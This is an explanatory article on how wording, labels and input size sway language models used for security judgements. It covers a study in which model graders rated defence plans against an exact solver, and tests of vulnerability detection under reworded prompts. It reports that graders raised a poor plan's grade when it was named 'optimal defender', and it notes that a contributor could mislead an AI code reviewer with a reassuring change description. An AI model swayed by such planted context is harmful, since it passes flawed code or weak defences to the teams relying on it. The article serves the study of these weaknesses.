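# How wording and input size affect language models used for security decisions

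## Security judgements and what makes them reliable

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing and code. Security teams now use them for questions that analysts used to answer alone, mostly as decision support, where the model recommends an answer or ranks the options and a person or another system decides. Four tasks come up often.

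- Judging code: does this login function let an attacker slip commands into the database?
- Alert triage, which means deciding whether to dismiss a security alert or escalate it for further investigation: is a login from a new country at 3 a.m. an intrusion, or an employee on holiday?
- Extracting facts from threat reports, the accounts that security firms publish of attackers and their methods: which malware names and internet addresses appear in these forty pages?
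- Choosing controls, meaning security measures such as multi-factor authentication that make an attack step harder: with money for three measures out of ten, which three best protect the payroll system?

The tasks differ in what makes an answer right. A function is either vulnerable or not, although an expert may need days to establish which. An alert also has a definite cause, but investigators sometimes never find it. Anyone can check an address extracted from a threat report against the report in seconds. Choosing controls is different because a set of controls is best only under a stated model of how attackers move and what each measure costs. Analysts often draw that model as an attack graph, a map of the steps by which an attacker can reach a target. If the graph includes numerical values, an exact solver can compute the best affordable set. This reference optimum serves as the right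 answer as long as one accepts the model.

A security team also needs the answer to stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. A language model's answer can change between two identical runs or when someone rewords the question. Knowing how a model reaches a verdict helps to tell these two kinds of change apart.

### From prompt to verdict

The prompt is everything the model receives for one answer: the instruction, the code or alert, and whatever background the surrounding software adds. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why these systems vary, lay out what happens next. The model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

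p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the highest score dominates. A procedure called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The model produces the verdict "vulnerable" in this way.

Random sampling makes a model's judgements less repeatable when the leading answers have similar scores. In an invented example, only two tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen, "vulnerable" with a score of 2.0 and "safe" with 1.8. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 55 and 45 per cent. If the decoder samples at random from these probabilities, two runs on the same prompt will disagree about half the time. If the score for "vulnerable" were 5.8 instead, its probability would be 98 per cent, and only about one pair of runs in 28 would disagree.

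Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives their answers more opportunity to vary. Each token the model picks becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early difference in phrasing can lead to a different line of argument and a different verdict. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this variation grows further when the model can use tools. A changed word in a database query brings back different records, and the model bases the rest of its investigation on them.

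Even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the token with the highest score, a model can answer the same prompt differently because the scores themselves can shift slightly. Computers round decimal numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, 0.1 plus 10²⁰ minus 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the computer combines the first two numbers first, and 0.1 if it combines the last two first. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation that users see to the way servers group requests. A server processes several customers' prompts together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and determines the order of addition. The resulting differences in scores are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

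According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for its Claude models, users can no longer change the temperature from its default in Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, and requests that try to do so fail. The guide adds that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models.

If a model calls a function safe, then calls it vulnerable after a tester rephrases the question, the rephrasing may have changed the answer, or the model may have been answering almost at random from the start. In any test of wording, only repeated runs of the unchanged prompt can show how much the answer varies without rephrasing.

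### Three forms of framing

Framing is how a question and its context are presented, apart from the facts that should settle the answer. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) treats a model that scans code as a function of two inputs, the code and the context around it, either of which can change the verdict. It is hard to say which changes of context should leave the verdict unchanged. People use "framing" for at least three kinds of change (equivalent wording, a changed goal and added context), and the answer is different for each.

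Two descriptions have equivalent wording if they state the same facts and options. In the standard example from psychology, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. One group of 152 read that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose A.

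A second group, of 155, read the same story with the outcomes restated as deaths. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Under Programme D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. These programmes are the same as A and B, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. Yet 22 per cent chose C, so support for the certain option was 50 percentage points lower than in the first group. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

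Neither choice is a mistake on its own, because every option leaves 200 survivors on average and a reasonable person may like or dislike the gamble. The fault appears only in comparing the two answers, so a tester can detect it without knowing the right answer. But if a model gives two different verdicts on one function, the tester learns from the comparison only that at least one is wrong.

Different students answered the two versions, so the experiment did not show any individual giving contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, the shift in the shares was large enough to imply that roughly half the students or more would have answered differently under the other wording. With a language model, a tester can give both versions to the same system in separate sessions and measure the flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes when only the presentation changes.

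Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by the way people value gains and losses. People measure outcomes from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost adds less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, against 8.2 for a one-in-three chance of saving 600, so people prefer the certain option. Described as losses, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of 20, against 16.3 for a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, so people prefer the gamble. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities. This explanation is about people, and a model trained on human writing might reproduce the pattern of answers without any similar internal process.

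Two wordings are equivalent only if they give the reader the same facts. The questionnaire told students to treat the estimates as exact because someone who reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" has received different facts. In security, "this filter stops 95 of every 100 phishing messages" is equivalent to "this filter lets 5 of every 100 through". "This filter lets some phishing through" leaves out the rate, so a model that reacts differently to it may be reacting to the missing information.

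Changing the goal stated in an instruction can justify a different verdict on the same code. Shahriar and colleagues contrast an instruction to "verify this code meets security standards" with one to "identify security threats". The two can imply different levels of harm from a missed flaw and a false alarm, and a sensible verdict depends on those levels. If p is the probability that the code is flawed, M the harm from missing a flaw and F the harm from a false alarm, then flagging the code is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is above F / (F + M). The cut-off is 10 per cent if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and 50 per cent if they are equally harmful.

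A tool should flag a function with a 30 per cent chance of a flaw during the final inspection of a payment system, but perhaps not during a routine check where every flag stops a developer's work. The purpose of the check changes the right verdict but not the probability of a flaw. A tool that reports probabilities should therefore give the same figure whichever purpose its instructions state, unless the instructions also contain information about the code. If a tool reports only "safe" or "vulnerable", its users cannot tell whether the instructions moved the cut-off or distorted its reading of the code.

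Added context is everything else the model receives with the case, such as the author's name, a description of the change, or an anchor, meaning an earlier verdict or figure that the model sees before it judges. Some of this is evidence and should affect the judgement. Suppose that 20 of every 100 functions in a project are flawed, and that a static analyser, a program that inspects code for defects without running it, flags 80 per cent of the flawed functions and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 functions, it flags 16 flawed and 8 sound. A reviewer who knows only that the analyser flagged a function should put the chance of a flaw at 16 in 24, or 67 per cent. For an unflagged function, the chance is 4 in 76, or about 5 per cent. A reviewer who cannot settle the question from the code should therefore take the analyser's verdict into account.

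The more that can be determined from the code itself, the less a security judgement should depend on context such as the author's record. For example, a check on the length of an input is either present or missing, regardless of who wrote the code. An author's record may help a team decide what to inspect first, or fill a gap when part of the program is unavailable, but it is a poor reason to overrule what the code plainly does. The source of the context also matters. Shahriar and colleagues note that PR-Agent, a tool that uses language models to review proposed code changes, includes the contributor's own titles and descriptions in the prompt. A contributor who wants to hide a flaw can write a reassuring description, so the description is weak evidence of safety.

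When added context changes a model's verdict, the change is an error only if it is larger than the context justifies. To show this, a study needs either context with no evidential value, such as a random number, or a measure of how reliable the context is. Terminology in this area is not settled. Shahriar and colleagues use "framing" only for the wording of the task and its consequences, and call the influence of an author's reputation a halo effect.

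### Three senses of scale

"Scale" also covers different things, and a tool can cope with one of them and fail at another.

Input length is the amount of text a model must process at once. A model's context window is the upper limit on that amount, which Anthropic gives as 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 5. The size of the window doesn't show how well the model uses a detail in the middle of a long input, which only testing can determine.

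A problem's complexity is the number of possibilities and interactions that affect the answer. If a company can either buy or skip each of 10 controls, there are 1,024 possible combinations. With 30 controls there are more than a billion, yet the description of the problem still fits on a page or two. A long log file can be a simple problem if it contains one suspicious line that anybody would recognise.

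The number of cases is how many separate judgements the tool makes. Each alert may be no harder to judge in a set of ten thousand short alerts than in a set of ten. But at the same error rate, more cases produce more errors, and somebody has to deal with them.

### Counting errors

For tasks where the tool either flags a case or lets it pass, there are three main measures. Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities or attacks that the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. The example below uses invented counts for 1,000 functions, of which 100 are flawed and 900 are sound.

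| Tool | Flawed, flagged (of 100) | Sound, flagged (of 900) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, neutral prompt | 60 | 90 | 60% | 10% | 40% | 87% |
| Same model, alarming prompt | 80 | 220 | 80% | 24% | 27% | 76% |
| Better detector | 80 | 90 | 80% | 10% | 47% | 89% |
| Program that always answers "safe" | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | none flagged | 90% |

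With the alarming prompt, the model catches 20 more flaws but also raises 130 more false alarms. This is a threshold shift, meaning the model flags functions more readily but is no better at telling flawed ones from sound ones. Measuring only recall would make the change look like an improvement, because recall doesn't count false alarms. The better detector catches the same 80 flaws with no extra false alarms.

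Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for this problem, measures how well a detector separates flawed functions from sound ones. It assumes that each function has a degree of suspicion, which follows one bell curve for flawed functions and another, of equal width, for sound ones. The distance between the curves is z(recall) − z(false positive rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. This distance is about 1.53 for both the neutral and alarming prompts, and 2.12 for the better detector. The figures are only a guide, because real tools may not follow bell curves, but they show why recall alone is weak evidence of how well a detector separates the two groups.

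Not all of these measures apply to every task. When a tool extracts facts from a threat report, recall and precision still make sense, but the false positive rate does not, because nobody can count everything the tool correctly left out. When a model chooses controls, the natural measure is how far its choice falls short of the reference optimum.

The program in the last row of the table calls every function sound. It is useless for finding flaws, but it has the highest share of correct verdicts because 90 per cent of the functions are sound. Its flip rate is also zero, since no rewording, author's name or earlier verdict changes its answer, so consistency alone is not a good reason to choose a program.

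Inconsistency limits accuracy. When a yes-or-no verdict flips between two equivalent wordings, exactly one answer is wrong. If 20 per cent of verdicts flip, the error rate averaged over the two wordings must be at least 10 per cent, whichever functions are actually flawed. Total scores can hide these flips. Suppose a model has 60 per cent recall, and a rewording makes it flag ten flawed functions it used to pass and pass ten others it used to flag. Recall stays at 60 per cent, and the twenty changed verdicts show up only when someone compares the answers function by function.

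## Choosing defences: models compared with a computed optimum

Malacaria and Zhang (August 2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, used an exact solver to test language models in two roles. The models chose sets of controls for seven attack graphs and graded sets of controls, including their own choices and the solver's. The graders were ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.1, and models from the same four families made the choices.

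### The attacker's best remaining path

Risk in this study is the attacker's chance of success on the best path that the defences leave open. The nodes of an attack graph stand for positions an attacker can hold, such as control of a workstation, and the edges stand for attack steps. A path succeeds only if every step on it does, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For a set of controls s, the risk is

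R(s) = max over all paths π of ∏ p_e(s), taken over the steps e on π

Here p_e(s) is the probability that step e succeeds when the controls in s are in place. The defender commits to a set of controls first. The attacker sees that set and takes the best path, so the defender wants the affordable set with the lowest R.

Suppose an attacker at node 0 can reach a database at node 3 through node 1 or node 2, and every undefended step succeeds. Control a cuts the success probability of step 0-1 to 0.1, control b cuts that of step 1-3 to 0.2, and control c cuts that of step 0-2 to 0.5. The budget covers two controls.

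| Controls bought | Path 0-1-3 | Path 0-2-3 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| a and c | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b and c | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two strongest controls, a and b, almost close the path through node 1, so the attacker goes through node 2 instead. Any pair that includes c, the weakest control, halves the risk. Buying all three would still leave the risk at 0.5, because the path through node 2 determines it. A control's value therefore depends on where it is placed and what else the defender buys, which a list of controls sorted by strength doesn't show.

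A person can check three pairs by hand, but for large graphs Malacaria and Zhang use a solver from Khouzani, Liu and Malacaria (2019), *Scalable min-max multi-objective cyber-security optimisation over probabilistic attack graphs*. The solver takes logarithms, which turn the product of probabilities along a path into a sum. If each step's length is the negative logarithm of its probability, the attacker's best path is the shortest one through the graph, and each control lengthens the steps it guards. The defender wants to make the shortest path as long as possible. Linear programming duality combines the attacker's search and the defender's choice into a single problem that standard software can solve exactly. Khouzani and colleagues report that solving a graph of 20,000 nodes typically takes less than four minutes.

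### Seven graphs and eight plans

The seven graphs describe attacks that security firms and public bodies have documented, from ransomware to the theft of payment-card data. The smallest has 6 nodes and the largest 30. Each control has a price and a level of disruption to normal work, and both are limited. Malacaria and Zhang set four budgets per graph, from tight to generous, except for the smallest graph, which had three, giving 27 cases in total.

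Each case had eight competing plans. The solver supplied the reference optimum, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok supplied one plan each. A rule called Greedy bought the strongest controls until the budget ran out, ignoring the graph. Another, called Coverage, bought the controls that guarded the most steps, ignoring their strength. For the eighth, the researchers deliberately searched for a bad plan, one that spent at least 80 per cent of the budget but still left the attacker a high chance of success.

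The four graders received the graph, the controls and all eight plans, which had neutral names from "defender_A" to "defender_H". The prompt defined risk as the highest remaining path probability, and the graders gave each plan one of six grades, from "very bad" (1) to "excellent" (6). With four graders and 27 cases, each kind of plan received 108 grades.

The choosers and graders were given two ratings for each control, one for its effectiveness and one for the confidence in that estimate, each high, medium or low. For the solver, the researchers converted the nine combinations into success probabilities, from 0.1 for high effectiveness with high confidence to 0.9 for low effectiveness with low confidence. The choosers and graders were not given these probabilities, so the models worked with less precise information than the solver.

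Overall, the graders ranked the plans sensibly. The optimal plan averaged 4.82, the four models' plans between 4.29 and 4.63, Coverage 3.91, Greedy 3.55 and the poor plan 1.76. The models' own plans came close to the lowest possible risk on the first four graphs but left clearly more risk on the other three.

The optimum stood out most under the moderate budget, where it averaged 5.43 and the next-best plans averaged 4.82. Under the generous budget it averaged 4.29, below ChatGPT's plans at 4.71 and Gemini's at 4.58. Malacaria and Zhang suggest that any reasonable plan comes close to the optimum when there is plenty of money. This would explain equal grades, but not a lower grade for the optimum, since no other plan can beat it on risk. By the prompt's own definition, the lower grade is a mistake unless the gap is due to chance. Each of these averages is based on only 24 grades.

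### Grades on larger graphs

Malacaria and Zhang computed a rank correlation for each graph to measure how well grades followed risk. A value of −1 would mean that plans with lower risk always received higher grades, and 0 would mean no tendency either way.

| Graph | Nodes | Attack paths | Controls | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Industrial plant, simple | 6 | 2 | 5 | −0.867 |
| 2. Ransomware | 7 | 2 | 37 | −0.581 |
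| 3. Industrial plant, extended | 15 | 12 | 16 | −0.731 |
| 4. Software supply chain | 14 | 1 | 13 | −0.558 |
| 5. Cloud abuse | 15 | 6 | 11 | −0.355 |
| 6. Payment-card theft | 20 | 12 | 13 | −0.315 |
| 7. Container platform (Kubernetes) | 30 | 44 | 17 | −0.266 |

Claude's plans show one way the grading went wrong. Of the four models' plans, they came closest to the optimum in risk but received the lowest average grade. On graphs 1 to 4, they ranked on average only 0.11 places lower by grade than by risk, but on graphs 5 to 7 they ranked 2.19 places lower, in a field of eight. Malacaria and Zhang inspected these plans and found that Claude had combined controls with weak individual ratings into a set that protected the target well. Control c in the example above is one such control, and a grader that simply adds up the strength of the controls will mark down any plan that includes it. The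 researchers infer that the graders use such shortcuts on complex graphs. The grades fit that explanation but cannot confirm it, because they don't show how a model arrived at them.

Size may not have caused the decline, because the graphs also differ in the kind of attack they describe. Graphs 3 and 5 both have 15 nodes and almost the same number of edges, but their correlations are −0.731 and −0.355, and graph 3 has the stronger correlation despite having more paths and controls. Only graphs 1 and 3 describe roughly the same kind of attack. Graph 3 extends graph 1 from 6 nodes to 15, and the correlation weakens only from −0.867 to −0.731.

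The grading instructions may also have lowered the correlations. Graders had to compare plans within each budget and use at least three or four different grades, but Malacaria and Zhang then pooled the results across budgets. A bad plan with a generous budget can leave less risk than the best plan with a tight one, yet a perfect grader would call the first "very bad" and the second "excellent". Pooling therefore weakens the correlation even when no grade is wrong, especially on graphs where money makes a large difference to risk.

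Some of the published p-values, which give the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance, do not match the sample sizes. The paper counts 96 observations for graph 1 and 128 for each of the others. On graph 5, a correlation of −0.355 with 128 observations implies a p-value of about 0.00004, but the paper gives one below 0.00000001. The values for graphs 5 to 7 are all too small, and those for graphs 1 to 4 are all far too large. The counts are also inflated, because they include each plan four times, once per grader. Graph 7 has only 32 distinct plans, and with 32 observations a correlation of −0.266 has a p-value of about 0.14, which is weak evidence that the grades followed risk there at all. A rough calculation on 24 and 32 plans suggests that the difference between the smallest and largest graphs is still too big to be due to chance. But those graphs represent two different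 scenarios, so showing a trend with size would require several graphs of each size for the same kind of attack.

### Solvers written by the models

Malacaria and Zhang also asked the models, through their chat applications, to write a program that finds the best plan for any attack graph. They used ChatGPT Thinking 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2 Expert. The prompt described the data, gave a small worked example and forbade programs that try every combination. The researchers then ran the four programs on 36 randomly generated graphs with 10 to 90 nodes.

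These graphs separate the effect of size from that of scenario, since they differ only in how the generator drew them. Choosing the best controls also becomes hard quickly as the graphs grow. A graph of 10 nodes had 5 controls and a budget for 2, which makes 10 possible pairs. A graph of 90 nodes had 45 controls and a budget for 22, which makes more than four trillion possible combinations.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each came up with the logarithm method but not the duality step that makes the reference solver fast. Gemini wrote a search that discards groups of combinations once it can show that none of them will be the best. Every run that finished found a plan with the lowest possible risk. ChatGPT's program exceeded the 25-minute limit on one 70-node graph, and Gemini's did so on seven graphs. On the large graphs, Claude's and Grok's programs had median running times about eight times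 that of the reference solver. Malacaria and Zhang put the slowdown across all four programs at ten to a hundred times.

As the problem grew, these programs took longer but still gave correct answers. Slowness is easier to manage than a wrong grade, because the user can see that the program has not finished. A team can check such a program on small graphs against a full list of combinations, and the name of a plan can't influence it. However, the program needs a number for the effectiveness of every control, which the graders did without. Four programs are also too few to show how often a model would write a faulty one.

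### Calling a poor plan "optimal"

The main experiment hid the origin of every plan. In further runs, Malacaria and Zhang renamed one plan without changing its controls. When they named the poor plan "optimal defender", its average grade rose from 1.76 to 3.44. When they gave the true optimum the same name, its average grade rose by 0.98 out of a possible 1.18. Calling the optimum a poor strategy lowered its grade by 0.44 on average, but the median change was zero.

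The flattering name had a much larger effect than the damaging one, even though the optimum had nearly as much room to fall as the poor plan had to rise. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports a similar imbalance when a model accepts or rejects answers to test questions after seeing some graded examples. Showing the model mostly acceptances pushed its acceptance rate well above the human consensus, but showing it an equally large majority of rejections did not push the rate below that consensus.

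Malacaria and Zhang repeated the test with two other grading prompts. In one, they left out the definition of risk and asked about the strengths and weaknesses of each plan, considering the effectiveness of its controls, its use of the budget and its coverage of attack paths. In the other, they asked the same question but requested numerical scores instead of the six grades.

| Grading prompt | Poor plan, neutral name | Poor plan named "optimal" | True optimum, neutral name | Cases where the renamed poor plan scored higher |
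|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk defined, six grades | 1.76 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 26% |
| General strengths and weaknesses, six grades | 2.17 | 4.40 | 4.59 | 43% |
| General strengths and weaknesses, numerical scores | 3.32 | 5.30 | 4.74 | 71% |

In the last column, the optimum's score comes from the earlier run with neutral names. The run with the renamed plan also included the optimum, but the published comparison doesn't use that score, so the column doesn't show how often a grader saw both plans together and preferred the worse one. Even so, 26 per cent is high, because the poor plan would beat the optimum in about 4 per cent of cases if the two plans' grades varied independently, in the same proportions as under neutral names.

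The rise from 26 to 71 per cent under the looser prompts came mainly from a smaller gap between the neutral scores of the optimum and the poor plan. That gap was 3.06 points with risk defined but only 1.42 under the third prompt. The name added 1.68 points under the first prompt, 2.23 under the second and 1.98 under the third, a modest difference, but with the smaller gap a similar increase put the poor plan ahead of the optimum much more often. A clear definition of risk and a request for distinct grades protected the ranking mainly by keeping the scores of good and bad plans far apart.

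Changing the prompt also changed the grades of plans with neutral names. Greedy's grade rose from 3.55 under the first prompt to 3.92 and 4.55 under the others. This is partly legitimate, because Greedy buys effective controls, and a prompt sets a different goal if it lists effectiveness among its criteria and doesn't mention risk. On the payment-card graph, all four graders gave the highest numerical scores to a plan from Gemini that included point-to-point encryption, which protects card data on its way from the card reader. Practitioners widely recommend that control for this threat, but it covers the paths in this graph poorly. The preference disappeared when the graders used the six grades instead of numerical scores.

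A rise of 1.68 points is hard to justify on the basis of an unexplained name. The graders had the graph, the controls and the definition of risk, and a plan's name does not change whether it leaves a path open. Under neutral names they had placed more than four-fifths of the poor plans in the two lowest grades, so they could recognise the fault. The name could still be informative, because a plan that a solver had really certified as optimal would deserve a high grade, and the prompt did not say who had chosen the name or why. If the graders were told that the names had been chosen at random, the name would carry no information, and any remaining rise would be an error.

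Malacaria and Zhang report no repeat of the runs with neutral names, so their data do not show how much the grades vary when nothing changes. The 108 grades also come from fewer separate runs, because each grader covered all the budgets of a graph in a single answer, giving 28 answers per condition. Random variation moves grades in both directions, so it would not by itself raise an average by 1.68 points, but it does affect any count of individual cases. A proper baseline would include both repeats and neutral rewordings of the prompt.

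### Removing the graph

The graders could tell good plans from bad without knowing the names of the controls. Malacaria and Zhang replaced the names with "control_1", "control_2" and so on, to test whether the graders were recognising familiar controls such as multi-factor authentication and ignoring the structure of the attack. The average scores barely changed, with the optimum receiving 4.77, Greedy 3.77 and the poor plan 1.82.

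When the researchers removed the attack graph as well, Greedy's average grade rose to 5.42, the highest of all, and the optimum's fell to 4.31. Without the graph, nothing in the prompt shows that a path is open, so the strongest controls look like the best purchase. In the worked example, a reader who knew only the strength of a, b and c would buy a and b and leave the risk at 1. It is reasonable for the grades to change when facts are removed, but such a high average, between "very good" and "excellent", gives the user no hint that the deciding information was missing. The models had little opportunity to say so, however, because they were required to answer with one grade for every plan.

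A team without an attack graph might ask a model to draft one. Malacaria and Zhang had the four models reconstruct the seven graphs from partial descriptions, always telling them the exact number of nodes and edges. The same four models scored the results against the originals on a scale of 0 to 10. When the description was cut from a full account of the scenario to a bare list of controls, the score for overall fidelity fell from 7.57 to 6.03, while the score for the realism of the attack paths fell only from 9.11 to 8.54. If those scores are right, a drafted graph can contain realistic attack paths and still misrepresent the system the team has to defend, so someone who knows the network needs to check it before anyone computes a plan from it.

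### Models grading under their own names

Models that grade their own work may favour it. To test for this, Malacaria and Zhang swapped the names on the four models' plans so that each grader saw its own name on another model's plan. Compared with the neutral run, ChatGPT scored the plan under its name 0.33 points higher and Claude 0.11 higher, while Gemini scored it 0.26 lower and Grok 0.19 lower. The median change for each model and the overall average change were zero, so the experiment found no general preference. Malacaria and Zhang mention "moderate self-preference effects" in their introduction, but conclude from these figures that the effect may not exist in their panel.

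The result concerns only names, so it doesn't show whether a model favours its own plans when nobody tells it who wrote them. The runs do partly make up for the missing repeats, because they were fresh runs with changed names and the averages moved by at most a third of a point. The effect of the word "optimal" was about five times as large.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied authorship with later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Ten models picked sets of story elements, such as characters and settings, from a common list, and each model then rated every set three times. Runs without labels served as the baseline. In those runs, the models' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness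 of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

Models scored the same selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. All ten models tended this way, regardless of who had actually made the selection. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores when told the selection was its own, GPT-5.5 lowered them when told it was another model's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 did both. Stories have no correct score, and Chae and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to tasks with a checkable answer. But their design includes the repeats and the baseline that the security study lacks, and their results show that labels still affected the judgements of models released in spring 2026.

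### Assumed numbers and the researchers' replies

The reference optimum depends on estimates of each control's effectiveness, because nobody can observe the true values. Malacaria and Zhang acknowledge this and use "optimal" only to mean optimal under their model. The model assumes that every undefended step succeeds and that controls work independently. It also combines effectiveness and confidence into one number, which a careful analyst might dispute. A control with high effectiveness but low confidence leaves the attacker a success probability of 0.3, while one with medium effectiveness and high confidence leaves 0.4, so the first ranks higher. A grader who prefers proven controls would reverse that order without misreading the graph.

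They argue that hiding the numbers makes the comparison more conservative, because models that agree with the solver must have done so through their own reasoning. That is fair when they agree, but hiding the numbers also makes disagreements harder to interpret, since a grader may have read the graph correctly and weighed the verbal ratings differently from the hidden numbers.

They also reply that the exact numbers matter little, and cite their own earlier paper, *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support* (Zhang and Malacaria, 2025). According to its abstract, inaccurate measurements "can significantly influence model outcomes", and the paper develops methods for choosing plans that hold up across many possible values. The worked example shows how both statements can be true. Control c belongs in the best pair whatever its exact strength, because without it one path is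 completely open, but its best partner depends on the exact numbers. If c cut step 0-2 to 0.05, the two pairs would no longer tie, because a and c would leave a risk of 0.1 and b and c a risk of 0.2. Wrong numbers are therefore unlikely to turn the deliberately poor plan into a good one, but they could easily change the order of plans that are all close to the optimum. The finding that graders undervalue Claude's plans on large graphs depends on that order.

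The strongest reply to doubts about the computed optimum is that the naming tests don't depend on it. If the same plan receives two grades under two names, the name has changed the grade, whatever the right grade was. This is a good defence of the rise from 1.76 to 3.44, but not of the correlations between grades and risk, which do depend on the optimum.

No human experts graded the plans. Malacaria and Zhang explain that experts often disagree about such investments and would not provide a ground truth either. Their grades could still have been compared with the models'. People also respond to framing, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, and a security manager might well grade a plan higher after hearing that it is optimal. The study shows that the models' grades depend on names, but it did not test whether an analyst's grades would depend on them less.

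Their recommendations include neutral names, grades in words and panels of several models. A panel evens out the oddities of single models, such as ChatGPT's high grades for Greedy under the second prompt, but it is less effective against an error that its members share. For example, all four graders gave the poor plan an average of at least 3.22 when it was named "optimal defender".

### Tests on other models

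As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of this study on newer models. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test against a computed optimum. It covers the placement of honeypots, which are decoy machines that no legitimate user has reason to touch. An attacker can learn to avoid a fixed decoy, so the best defence is usually random, and the model has to state how often a decoy should guard each step. The score is the gap between the computed optimum and what the defender achieves against an attacker who responds perfectly.

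The test used 1,524 cases on generated networks of 8 to 25 nodes. Spreading the decoys evenly over all the options, a rule that ignores the network, left a gap of 480 points. Without special training, four commercial models (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Mini and Nano versions of GPT-5) did worse, with gaps of 511 to 541, and six smaller open models did worse still. After training on solved examples, five of those six beat the even spread, and the best, Mistral-7B, cut the gap to 217.

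These figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models, because the four commercial models tested were all inexpensive versions. They also combine the effects of poor strategy and poor formatting. Between 38 and 57 per cent of the commercial models' answers were not valid lists of probabilities, and Sayed and colleagues scored what they could read without correcting it. They report that performance was "largely invariant" between 8 and 25 nodes but varied with the number of placements to choose from and the kind of change in the network. All their networks came from one generator, so a change of scenario could not be mistaken for an effect of size. This result is further reason to doubt that the number of nodes explains the declining correlations in the study of controls.

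The exact solver took a tenth of a second per case in this test, while the language models took between 1.3 and 20.5 seconds. At this size, a team that already has the graph and the numbers gains nothing by asking a model for the final choice. Malacaria and Zhang recommend that models assist within a structured process and that teams check the models' proposals against an optimiser. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) describes a design for networks of connected devices in which a fixed optimisation procedure makes the final choice of defences. The procedure scores each defence by its suitability minus the resources it uses, such as memory and energy, then adds a bonus for defences that work well together and subtracts a large penalty for those that conflict. The name given to a plan does not affect such a procedure, but any error in the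 suitability scores will carry through to its choice.

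## Judging code: the same program under different descriptions

Whether a function is vulnerable does not depend on a model of the attacker or on estimates of how well each control works. Researchers usually label functions from a project's repair history, counting a function as vulnerable before developers repair it and as fixed afterwards. The two versions often differ by only a few lines, so a model has to detect the flaw itself to tell them apart.

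### Asking the same question in other words

The first tests used older models. Shahriar and colleagues cite Ullah and colleagues (2024), who found that even GPT-4 gave wrong answers after trivial changes to the code. In *Beyond Prompting*, Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato kept the code the same and varied the question. They gave GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2, both released by 2023, 77 vulnerable Java methods and their 77 fixed versions. Ten questions asked for flaws in slightly different words, such as "Do vulnerabilities exist in the following code?" and "Does the code below contain vulnerabilities?" Ten more asked whether the code was free of flaws. The models answered every prompt ten times at temperature zero, and reading the 123,200 answers took 350 hours.

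Rewording the question changed the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one figure, by up to 10 points. Asking about the absence of flaws made GPT-3.5 worse and occasionally helped Llama 2. This is close to a pure test of equivalent wording, because a "yes" to one question means the same as a "no" to the other. (One of the ten direct questions, "Could the code below be vulnerable?", is arguably easier to answer with "yes" than the rest.)

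When asked the ten direct questions without a request for step-by-step reasoning, both models had F1 scores between roughly 0.60 and 0.67. A program that calls every method vulnerable would score 0.67 on the same data, with 100 per cent recall and 50 per cent precision. The wording therefore affected models that had little skill at the task, and the tests of newer models have the same problem.

### Changing the author, the task or an earlier verdict

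In June 2026, Shahriar and colleagues published the largest test of context. They used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the fixed version of each, plus 1,242 vulnerable Java functions and 970 vulnerable Python functions. They tested five open models (Mistral Small 3, Qwen3 Coder Next, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick) and three commercial ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2). In every comparison, they kept the code the same and changed one of three things in the prompt. Each of the three had two variants, and each variant had a reassuring and an alarming version.

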